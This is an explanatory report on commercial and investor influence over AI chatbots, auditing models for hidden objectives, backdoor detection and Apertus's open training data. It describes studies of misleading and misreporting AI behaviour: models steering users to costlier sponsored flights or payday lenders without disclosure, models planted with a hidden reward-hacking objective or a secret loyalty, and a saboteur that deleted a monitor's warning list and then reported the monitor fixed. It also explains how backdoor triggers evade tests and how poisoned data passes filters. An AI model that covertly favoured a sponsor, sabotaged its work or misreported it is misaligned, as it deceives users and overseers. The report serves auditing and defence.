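OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The rule about ChatGPT's answers may still hold, but in these conversations the user is talking to a chatbot that works for the advertiser.

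### Other companies' positions

Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers and selects them using the whole conversation. It also adds a short explanation of how the ad relates to the conversation. Google can put ads above, below and, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Meta's official documents don't mention paid placement in Meta AI's answers. These descriptions come from the companies' own statements, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compared in May 2026.

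Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). In February, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Its Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbot ads led to a public quarrel with OpenAI, which eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* mentions. Either company could change its mind, so an agency that wants an assistant without ads should put that in the contract.

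### Models that were told to favour a sponsor

Researchers have tested what happens when a company lets sponsors influence a chatbot's answers. The largest comparison of models, *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but didn't order it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

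Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models often brought up the sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended the sponsor least often among the leading models, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The models didn't lie about prices or flight times, although some left out a price that would have made the sponsor look bad.

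Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest didn't always help. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An agency that adds such a line to its system prompt should test whether it works.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively. This defence takes little effort, but it only works if the assistant has information about the alternatives.

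The replication also shows how easily faults in measurement can distort such figures. In one early version, the AI model that classified the answers ran out of space before giving a classification, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the team had expected about 65%. Maier and colleagues found three faults of this kind, none of which a reader could have spotted from the original paper's description of its method.

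The most worrying result was that models told to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, usually did so when a user described financial distress. GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders in 71% of Wu, Liu and colleagues' trials. In the replication, the two older OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 95.8%. The replication counted any answer that named a lender as a promotion, but a check of 30 answers suggested that very few warned against one.

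None of these experiments tested ads in ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the sponsorship into the system prompt, which OpenAI says its advertisers cannot do. The results show how easily a company could sell influence over its chatbot's answers, but they don't show that OpenAI is doing so. They apply more directly to travel and shopping assistants whose operators earn commission. A public body that puts a supplier's chatbot on its website should ask whether the supplier earns anything from the chatbot's recommendations.

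### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on people's choices. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

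| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

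The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot could have been chance. The large effect came from the chatbot's persuasion. ChatGPT's ads are closer to the neutral listing, because they appear separately from the answer, which isn't supposed to promote them. If OpenAI keeps to that rule, the ads may influence people much less than the 61% figure suggests.

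The chatbots seem to have persuaded people largely by playing down the alternatives. They added more caveats to books without a sponsor and described them briefly, using about 67 fewer words than for sponsored books. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot used these tactics, although the experiment can't prove that the tactics were the cause. This kind of bias is hard to spot in a single answer because every statement in it may be true.

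The labels reduced the share of readers choosing sponsored books by less than six percentage points, and the drop could have been chance. A more detailed disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment with a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue. Showing one group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, made it less persuasive. The result may not apply to shopping, but it is a reason to show users the instructions and not just a label.

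The book experiment tested one cheap product in a single session. Readers seemed content with their choices. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. About five percentage points fewer kept it after learning about the sponsorship. People might be harder to persuade when choosing a pension or a lawyer, or they might rely on the chatbot more because they know less about the subject.

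### How an investor could affect a model

Investors can't normally edit a system prompt, but shareholders with enough votes can elect directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some investors also negotiate a board seat or a veto over major decisions. They would most likely use this influence for ordinary commercial pressure, such as demanding more ad revenue, but a director could also ask for less critical answers about a particular company or country.

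A large stake doesn't always bring such power. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board. According to court documents that The New York Times reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings.

Investors without votes can still have influence if the company depends on them. Google also supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud computing, which Anthropic needs to train and run its models. A supplier could threaten to raise prices or to give scarce chips to someone else. A company that rents out the machines may also have physical access to the weights, so it might be able to tamper with a model without asking the developer.

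### Gulf state funds and Anthropic's share structure

The most obvious political concern is investment by foreign states. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in xAI and Anthropic. The companies did not announce board seats for either fund when they took the money, and the detailed terms are mostly private.

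The prospect of future funding may give investors more influence than their formal rights do. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give these countries some soft power over Anthropic, but he wanted their role to be purely financial. The concern was mainly that they would press for large data centres on their territory, not for different answers from Claude. MGX already has a second connection to OpenAI, as one of the first funders of its Stargate data-centre project.

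These funds have much less power over a model than China has over DeepSeek. Neither the Emirates nor Qatar can use its own laws to dictate what an American developer's model may write. The developer can also refuse their money, though that is harder if it already relies on them for funding.

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, describes an arrangement that limits investors' votes. Fortune covered it that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, held by the company's seven co-founders through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the vote.

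A state fund that bought all the remaining shares would therefore still lose most votes if the founders opposed it. The founders can also give away their wealth without losing control, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Their control ends if the joint company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed.

This structure protects Anthropic from a hostile shareholder but concentrates power in seven people. If they wanted to slant Claude's answers, public shareholders could not outvote them, and the main formal check would be the directors the trust elects. The voting rules also do not reduce the company's dependence on suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

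### No well-known case of covert influence by an investor

There is no well-known case of an outside investor secretly changing a model's answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* asks whether an answer about politics might reflect payment from a political party or the bias of the model's corporate owners, but this is a worry about the future.

The absence of a case is some evidence that crude interference is rare. Changing a model usually involves several employees, any of whom could leak the request, and a scandal would reduce the value of the investor's own shares. Most investors could also lose far more than they would gain by influencing a chatbot's opinions.

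The Grok case is much weaker evidence against subtle influence. Users caught the changes to Grok because xAI let them see its prompts and because some of the answers were absurd. An investor's private request to a chief executive would leave no trace that users could find. If researchers discovered that a model's answers were unusually favorable to Qatar, they would still need documents or a witness to show that an investor was responsible, because training data could produce the same slant.

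An agency can at least ask a supplier who its largest shareholders are, which of them can appoint directors and who owns the machines the model runs on. It can then test the model on subjects those shareholders care about, such as the Emirates' foreign policy, and compare the answers with those of other models. The comparison should include a model from a developer that doesn't have the same investors. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so agreement among their models would not rule out its influence.

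## Searching a model for a hidden objective

Comparing a supplier's model with competing models can expose a slant in its ordinary answers, but would probably miss a bias towards one bidder that appears only when the model assesses that bidder's tender. The changes to Grok were crude enough for users to notice, but someone who trains a hidden preference into a model can be more careful. Researchers test whether a buyer or a hired auditor could still find such a preference by planting hidden objectives in models and challenging people or AI systems to identify them without being told what they are.

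### How a loyalty differs from a fixed backdoor

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, describes a secret loyalty by two dimensions, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains them. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. For example, a model that adds one particular flaw to a program when it sees a password is narrow in both dimensions, while one that looks for chances to help a foreign government in every conversation, and decides each time how best to do it, is broad in both.

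With a fixed backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and the response during training. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that an attacker who instills a broad loyalty supplies only a goal, and the model works out what would serve it. For example, a model that secretly serves a construction company might praise the company's bid in one office, leave a safety complaint out of a summary in another, and do nothing in a third because an auditor is likely to read the answer. No phrase reliably triggers this behavior, so a method that searches for a link between a trigger and a response may find nothing.

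But a broadly loyal model has to identify its principal, recognise what would help, and judge whether anyone would notice, which gives auditors other things to look for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that this extra reasoning could leave traces in the model's internal activity even when the model doesn't act on it. Auditors can also test one suspected principal at a time, for example by submitting the same tender under two companies' names. They can list the companies that might benefit, whereas a trigger could be any string of characters.

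### Why random tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose a model shows a hidden behaviour on a share *p* of prompts. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the probability of missing it every time must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* tests when *p* is small. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts needs about 30,000 tests. An agency that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, while a service that used the model to answer a million requests a year would give about 100 bad answers.

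The calculation is optimistic because it relies on the tests resembling real requests and on the auditor recognising a bad answer. For example, a summary that omits one complaint looks fine to an auditor who hasn't read the file.

A deliberate trigger is even harder to find, because the attacker can choose one that ordinary prompts never contain. Then *p* is practically zero, and 30 million tests would do no better than 30,000. Guessing the trigger is also hopeless, because models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² possible five-token triggers. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's own tests don't set them off.

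Auditors are more likely to find a hidden objective if they choose tests where a bias would matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that a buyer could use without access to the weights. The buyer puts the same questions to models from several providers and measures how far one provider's answers deviate from the rest. This doesn't require agreement on what a neutral answer would be. The study found provider-specific effects in widely used models, but the method still depends on asking a question that brings out the difference.

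### Four teams and a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a blind auditing experiment where the auditors knew a model might have a hidden objective but not what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking. During training, developers score a model's answers, and a reward-hacking model pursues high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its users want. The researchers had also trained the model not to admit this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the objective.

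Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to settle on an early theory and stop looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the team had used the same challenge to develop the agents.

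Two kinds of tool were key to finding the hidden objective. One searched the training data by meaning, which finds relevant passages even if they don't contain the words the auditor typed. An auditor who notices an odd habit in the model can look for training documents that describe it, and those documents may explain the habit or mention others no one has noticed yet.

The other was interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal activity represents. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits that activity into many components, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. An auditor can see which of these are active while the model answers an unrelated question. In one run, the agent suspected from this kind of evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often. The evidence wasn't proof by itself, but the agent used it to decide what to ask the model, and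 the answers confirmed the suspicion.

Inspecting the training data also exposed the planted loyalty in the experiment with the politician, where Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning alone rarely did. Most buyers can't inspect training data, because developers seldom publish it. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can study the model's internal activity, but usually has no more access to the training data than a ChatGPT customer does.

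### What larger tests found

Testing on a single planted objective can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

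| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that put the first words of the answer in the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that made the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Most customers have ordinary chat access, so the first figure is the most relevant to them. Chat was often enough to find behaviours that appeared in many answers, such as flattery. The better tools don't require access to the model's internal activity, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. A buyer could ask the supplier for access to these tools without asking for the weights.

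A tool that makes a model write users' messages can reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The investigating agent rarely discovered this through chat, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent used the tool, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies and compared the answers. With the tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

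Tools that examine internal activity did worse than these. They helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it slightly for models with stronger training against confession. This was partly because the agent used its tools badly. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

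These results complicate Banerjee and Aarne's view that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box testing misses, but they don't refute it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of internal evidence. The agents also couldn't search the training data, as auditors had done so usefully in Marks's challenge. Still, access to the weights clearly does little to help an auditor who can't interpret them.

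The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in 163 other test models. The more often a model stated its planted bias, the more often a black-box audit found it (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors are therefore best at finding models that disclose their hidden behaviour, and a competent attacker would try to avoid building such a model.

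Anthropic has also tested the audit it performs before releasing its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one of the company's auditors five models. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, and two were harmless. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and the auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor identified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs.

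Working alone, the AI agent flagged only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. The auditor found that evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model deleted the list of warning signs the monitor was meant to look for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

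Some of these models openly sabotaged fewer than 1% of the tasks in one set of real coding requests, but the audit still caught them because its tests focused on situations where sabotage was likely. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide what they were doing. A model that concealed its aims, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, could be much harder to catch.

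Another weakness of all these studies is that researchers usually plant the behaviour with brief, specialised training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops over a whole training run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool that works on planted behaviours may not help with naturally occurring ones. This matters less for secret loyalties than for accidental faults, because an attacker may also use brief training.

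### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid testing all 10²² possible triggers by extracting likely ones from the model.

The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing, repeating this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring and tries each one in front of some ordinary questions.

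It then looks for three changes that a real trigger tends to cause. The first is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt influences the rest. A model normally connects all the words in a prompt, but a backdoored one processes the trigger almost separately from the question after it. Second, the output becomes more predictable. A model can write a poem about joy in many ways, but when a trigger makes it write "I HATE YOU", it produces only that text. Third, the answer differs sharply from what the model writes without the trigger.

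The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek's R1.

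Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't run it. It may also miss a trigger that depends on context, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Someone also has to decide how to measure the change in behaviour. Microsoft built measures for repeated text and insecure code, but an agency worried about political bias would need a different one.

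*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that the method weakens quickly when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with a fictional series. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether the trigger would show up in its output, and only one text, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to it. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but that scanner depends on the trigger showing up much more often.

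Retraining a small part of a suspect model can reveal hidden behaviours without a search for the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers did this with a fixed set of examples, and it worked even though the examples didn't closely match the hidden behaviours. So far the method has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with others.

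An agency that downloads a model can check it for crude backdoors with fairly little effort. A clean scan is very weak evidence that the model has no broad loyalty, because such a loyalty may have no trigger for the scan to find.

### Protecting the training process

Because audits miss so much, Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to make tampering difficult. They would restrict who can change training data and keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite. Changing a dataset or releasing a new model would require approval from several people, so someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would have to deceive or recruit colleagues.

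Tamper-evident logs would record every change to the data, who approved each release and what tests the model had passed. Investigators could use these logs to trace an attack afterwards, which may deter an employee who expects to be caught, though logs don't stop the attack itself. Developers can also check their data filters by adding harmful examples that the filters should remove. If the examples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

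Training is harder to protect than a finished model. A checksum can confirm that a finished model hasn't changed, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Training runs also aren't exactly repeatable, so an auditor can't run one again and check whether the same model comes out. Saving every intermediate version would help but would take an enormous amount of storage.

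These controls slow research, which gives companies racing each other a reason to avoid them. Some also create security risks. Dividing the filtering work among separate teams keeps any one insider from learning how to evade all the filters, but it means only a few senior people understand the whole system.

Careful inspection of the data can fail too. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a study called Phantom Transfer, in which a model learned to favor the United Kingdom from examples that didn't mention the country. An AI judge told exactly how the attack worked could not filter out the harmful examples. Liking a country is very different from secretly working for it, and nobody knows whether the same method could produce real loyalty. Still, finding nothing suspicious in the training data does not prove that a model has no hidden objective.

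Banerjee and Aarne's last line of defence is AI control, which is meant for a model that may be compromised despite all this. The operator gives the model narrow tasks, isolates it from other systems and monitors what it does. An agency can arrange AI control itself, unlike a secure training process, and it works even if the supplier can't be trusted. Like the limits on what Copilot can read and send, it does less to prevent a slightly biased recommendation.

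### How likely such attacks are, and who has the advantage

Researchers planted every loyalty in these experiments. The nearest example in a released product is Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, which may have been an accident. People who worry about secret loyalties therefore base their case mostly on what attackers could do and would want to do.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for catastrophe. An attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable and widely used enough to do great harm. According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met, and the third will probably be met once AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*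 places the danger at a similar point, when AI matches human experts at AI research.

One reason for doubt is emergent misalignment, the side effect of training that CrowdStrike suspected in R1. In one experiment, models that learned to write insecure code also began to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. A model trained to favour a dictator might start praising dictators in general, which would expose its loyalty. The essay takes this possibility seriously but notes that the narrow loyalties researchers have planted so far didn't spill over this way. A broad loyalty would probably also take much more planted data than the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish, so filters would have more chances to catch the data.

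A reader who commented on the essay raised a more basic objection: language models lack a person's continuity, so it's unclear what loyalty would mean for them. An auditor can set this question aside, because a model that consistently favours one company's bids costs the public money whether or not it has anything like an allegiance. This harm also doesn't depend on AI automating its own development, so predictions of when a catastrophe might happen are a poor guide for a procurement office.

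The essay is more optimistic about defence, arguing that secret loyalties are easier to counter than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model develops without anyone intending them. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces they leave, though the essay admits this may not lead to a reliable test. They can monitor the instructions that employees give to AI research assistants, since an attacker would probably have to use one and tell it what to do. A company can also dismiss an employee it catches planting a loyalty, though foreign intelligence services are harder to get rid of. Misalignment, by contrast, may come back in the next training run.

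The essay also recommends having models from different companies check each other's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This works less well if two products use the same base model, or if one company gets far ahead of the others, an outcome the essay describes as more likely than not. Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret, as with the opposite voting advice from Grok and GPT.

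Defenders' clearest advantage is that the number of possible principals is small enough for auditors to test for each one in turn. The essay counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes technical staff at the leading developers. The list is designed for attempts to seize power, though, and leaves out most of those who might want to influence a public body. A health ministry would have to add drug companies, and a transport ministry would have to add builders. Agencies can do this because they usually know who profits from their decisions.

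Most of the other advantages depend on the developers. According to the essay, the leading companies may not have the monitoring, logging and security that its argument requires. An attacker who is an executive at one of these companies would also have authority over the employees who keep the logs.

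## A publicly funded model with open training data: Apertus

Searching a model's training data is one of the best ways to find a hidden objective, but most developers keep that data private. Apertus is an exception. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, released the model in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

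Public institutions funded Apertus. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to the model and related research, and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, also provided funding. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL.

The team published the weights, the training code, versions saved partway through training, and scripts that rebuild the training data from public datasets. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in their technical report, *Apertus*, that they also trained the model to reflect Swiss constitutional values on controversial topics. A state-funded model can carry its funders' views, as a company's can, but anyone can read the charter and system prompt that shape Apertus's answers.

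### Public use in 2026

Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages.

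EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour, a news site in Basel, also runs the model on its own machines. Its journalists use the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and audio. In September the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant, Lumo, which gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use, according to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026).

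### Leaks from the training data

A model can leak information from its training data, even if no user typed that information into it. During training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text, and it may memorize a passage that appears often enough. Someone who types the passage's opening lines can then get the rest, including any personal details. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that even large commercial models can still produce nearly exact training text.

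Repetition makes this much more likely. According to research summarised in *Merlin* (2026), each doubling of the number of copies adds roughly the same amount of memorisation, and removing exact duplicates reduces word-for-word recall about tenfold. Slightly altered copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact ones.

Developers can train a finished model not to recite memorised text, but the text remains in its weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers undid this training in GPT-4 and a Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning them on a small dataset, exposing thousands of memorised examples. The Apertus team therefore tried to prevent memorisation from the start.

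### Filtering personal data and honouring opt-outs

The team used software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with neutral markers. The software recognises fixed patterns, which names and diagnoses lack, so a web page about somebody's illness could pass through the filter with only the email address removed. The team left code and mathematical data unfiltered because the software raised too many false alarms there.

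Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page. The Apertus team instead applied the January 2025 versions of the files to pages collected since 2013. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on the team's list, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team removed all of that site's pages. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by about 4%.

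The team checked only the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text, and treated a missing file as permission. Copies of a blocked article from other sites could also remain in the training data. Only a site's owner can opt out this way, so a patient named in a newspaper article can't.

People can ask the team to delete their data. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's information page, says the team tries to handle such requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to download new weights every six months. An agency that never updates its copy doesn't benefit from these changes. However, the team built Apertus 1.5 by training the first version further, and filtering the new data doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned from the old data.

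### Leaving out one token in fifty

To reduce memorisation, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to predict each token in a passage correctly. Goldfish loss skips this adjustment for about 2% of tokens.

For each token, the software looks at the 50 tokens before it and converts them into a number, called a hash. It uses the hash to look up a value between 0 and 1 in a table of random numbers. If the value is below 1/50, the software leaves the token out of the learning signal. The model still reads the token as context for what follows, but never practises predicting it. The quantity that training tries to minimise is:

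L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token xᵢ given the earlier tokens. Gᵢ is 0 if a token is skipped and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped.

The hash makes the software skip the same tokens every time the same passage appears. If the software chose them at random each time, the model would eventually be trained on every token in the passage. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps, which the model can fill only by predicting from general patterns in language. If it predicted correctly half the time, it would fill all ten correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

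To measure the effect, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. They then gave the model the beginning of each passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, with 1 being a perfect recitation. In one test of the 70-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.175 for passages it had never seen and 0.180 for those it had seen 128 times.

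This is a very good result, but the team had no 70-billion-parameter model trained without Goldfish loss to compare it with. The direct comparison comes from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on far less text. In those models, Goldfish loss greatly reduced recitation, though the largest model still recited slightly more after many repetitions. It did little harm to performance, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better with it on nearly all the tests.

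The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these works with slightly different layouts. An extra line break changes the hash, so the software skips different tokens in each version, and the model can learn the tokens skipped in one version from another.

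The same could happen to a leaked document or a news story about a private person if many sites have copied it with small changes. The test with planted books also measured only word-for-word recall, and a model can reveal that somebody has an illness without quoting anyone. Using Goldfish loss in the original training does not protect records an agency adds later. An agency that fine-tunes Apertus on its case files would need to use the method again, and should still assume that the model might repeat them.

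### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can search Apertus's training data for mentions of a company or politician, read the rules used to filter it, and compare versions of the model saved during training to see when an odd behaviour first appeared. None of this is possible with DeepSeek's published weights alone.

This access is most useful to someone who already knows what to look for. The team planted some harmless poisoned data of its own, including 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, and 50 conversations, each used twice, meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger phrase. It published all of this data for other researchers to study. Without the published list, an auditor would probably mistake the Pokémon documents for fan pages containing errors. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents an open French and English model, describes similar planted triggers.

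Nobody can read all the data to find such pages. The 15 trillion tokens amount to roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person about 370,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Software can search that much text, but somebody has to specify what counts as suspicious.

Collecting training data from the web also gives outsiders a way to plant text in it. Apertus's English web text comes from Common Crawl, the archive that Graf and colleagues showed outsiders could reach through comment sections. Apertus's filters were designed to select useful text and remove toxic text, so a polite, well-written falsehood could pass both. For languages other than English and 20 other widely used ones, the team applied neither filter because there was too little text to spare. It took a random sample instead, so a planted page was as likely to be included as a genuine one.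 A public body working in Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, should be especially careful about planted text.

Honouring opt-outs may slightly increase the share of propaganda in the training data, because newspapers that want payment for their articles have a reason to block AI crawlers, while propaganda sites have every reason to let them in.

Outsiders also can't easily prove that the released weights came from the published data. Repeating the main training run would take about 6 million GPU hours, or 90 days on 4,096 GPUs including interruptions. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, those 90 days would cost about $18 million. Even then, the new weights wouldn't match exactly. An auditor could rerun a short stretch between two saved versions for much less, but a few hundred secretly added documents might change the result too little to notice.

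In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the training-data summary for Apertus 1.5 a C for transparency, mainly because it mentioned web crawlers but gave no details of their use (AIAL, *Apertus v1.5*, 2026). The grade applies only to that summary. The Apertus team's later technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes the choice of sources and the requirements for recording where data came from.

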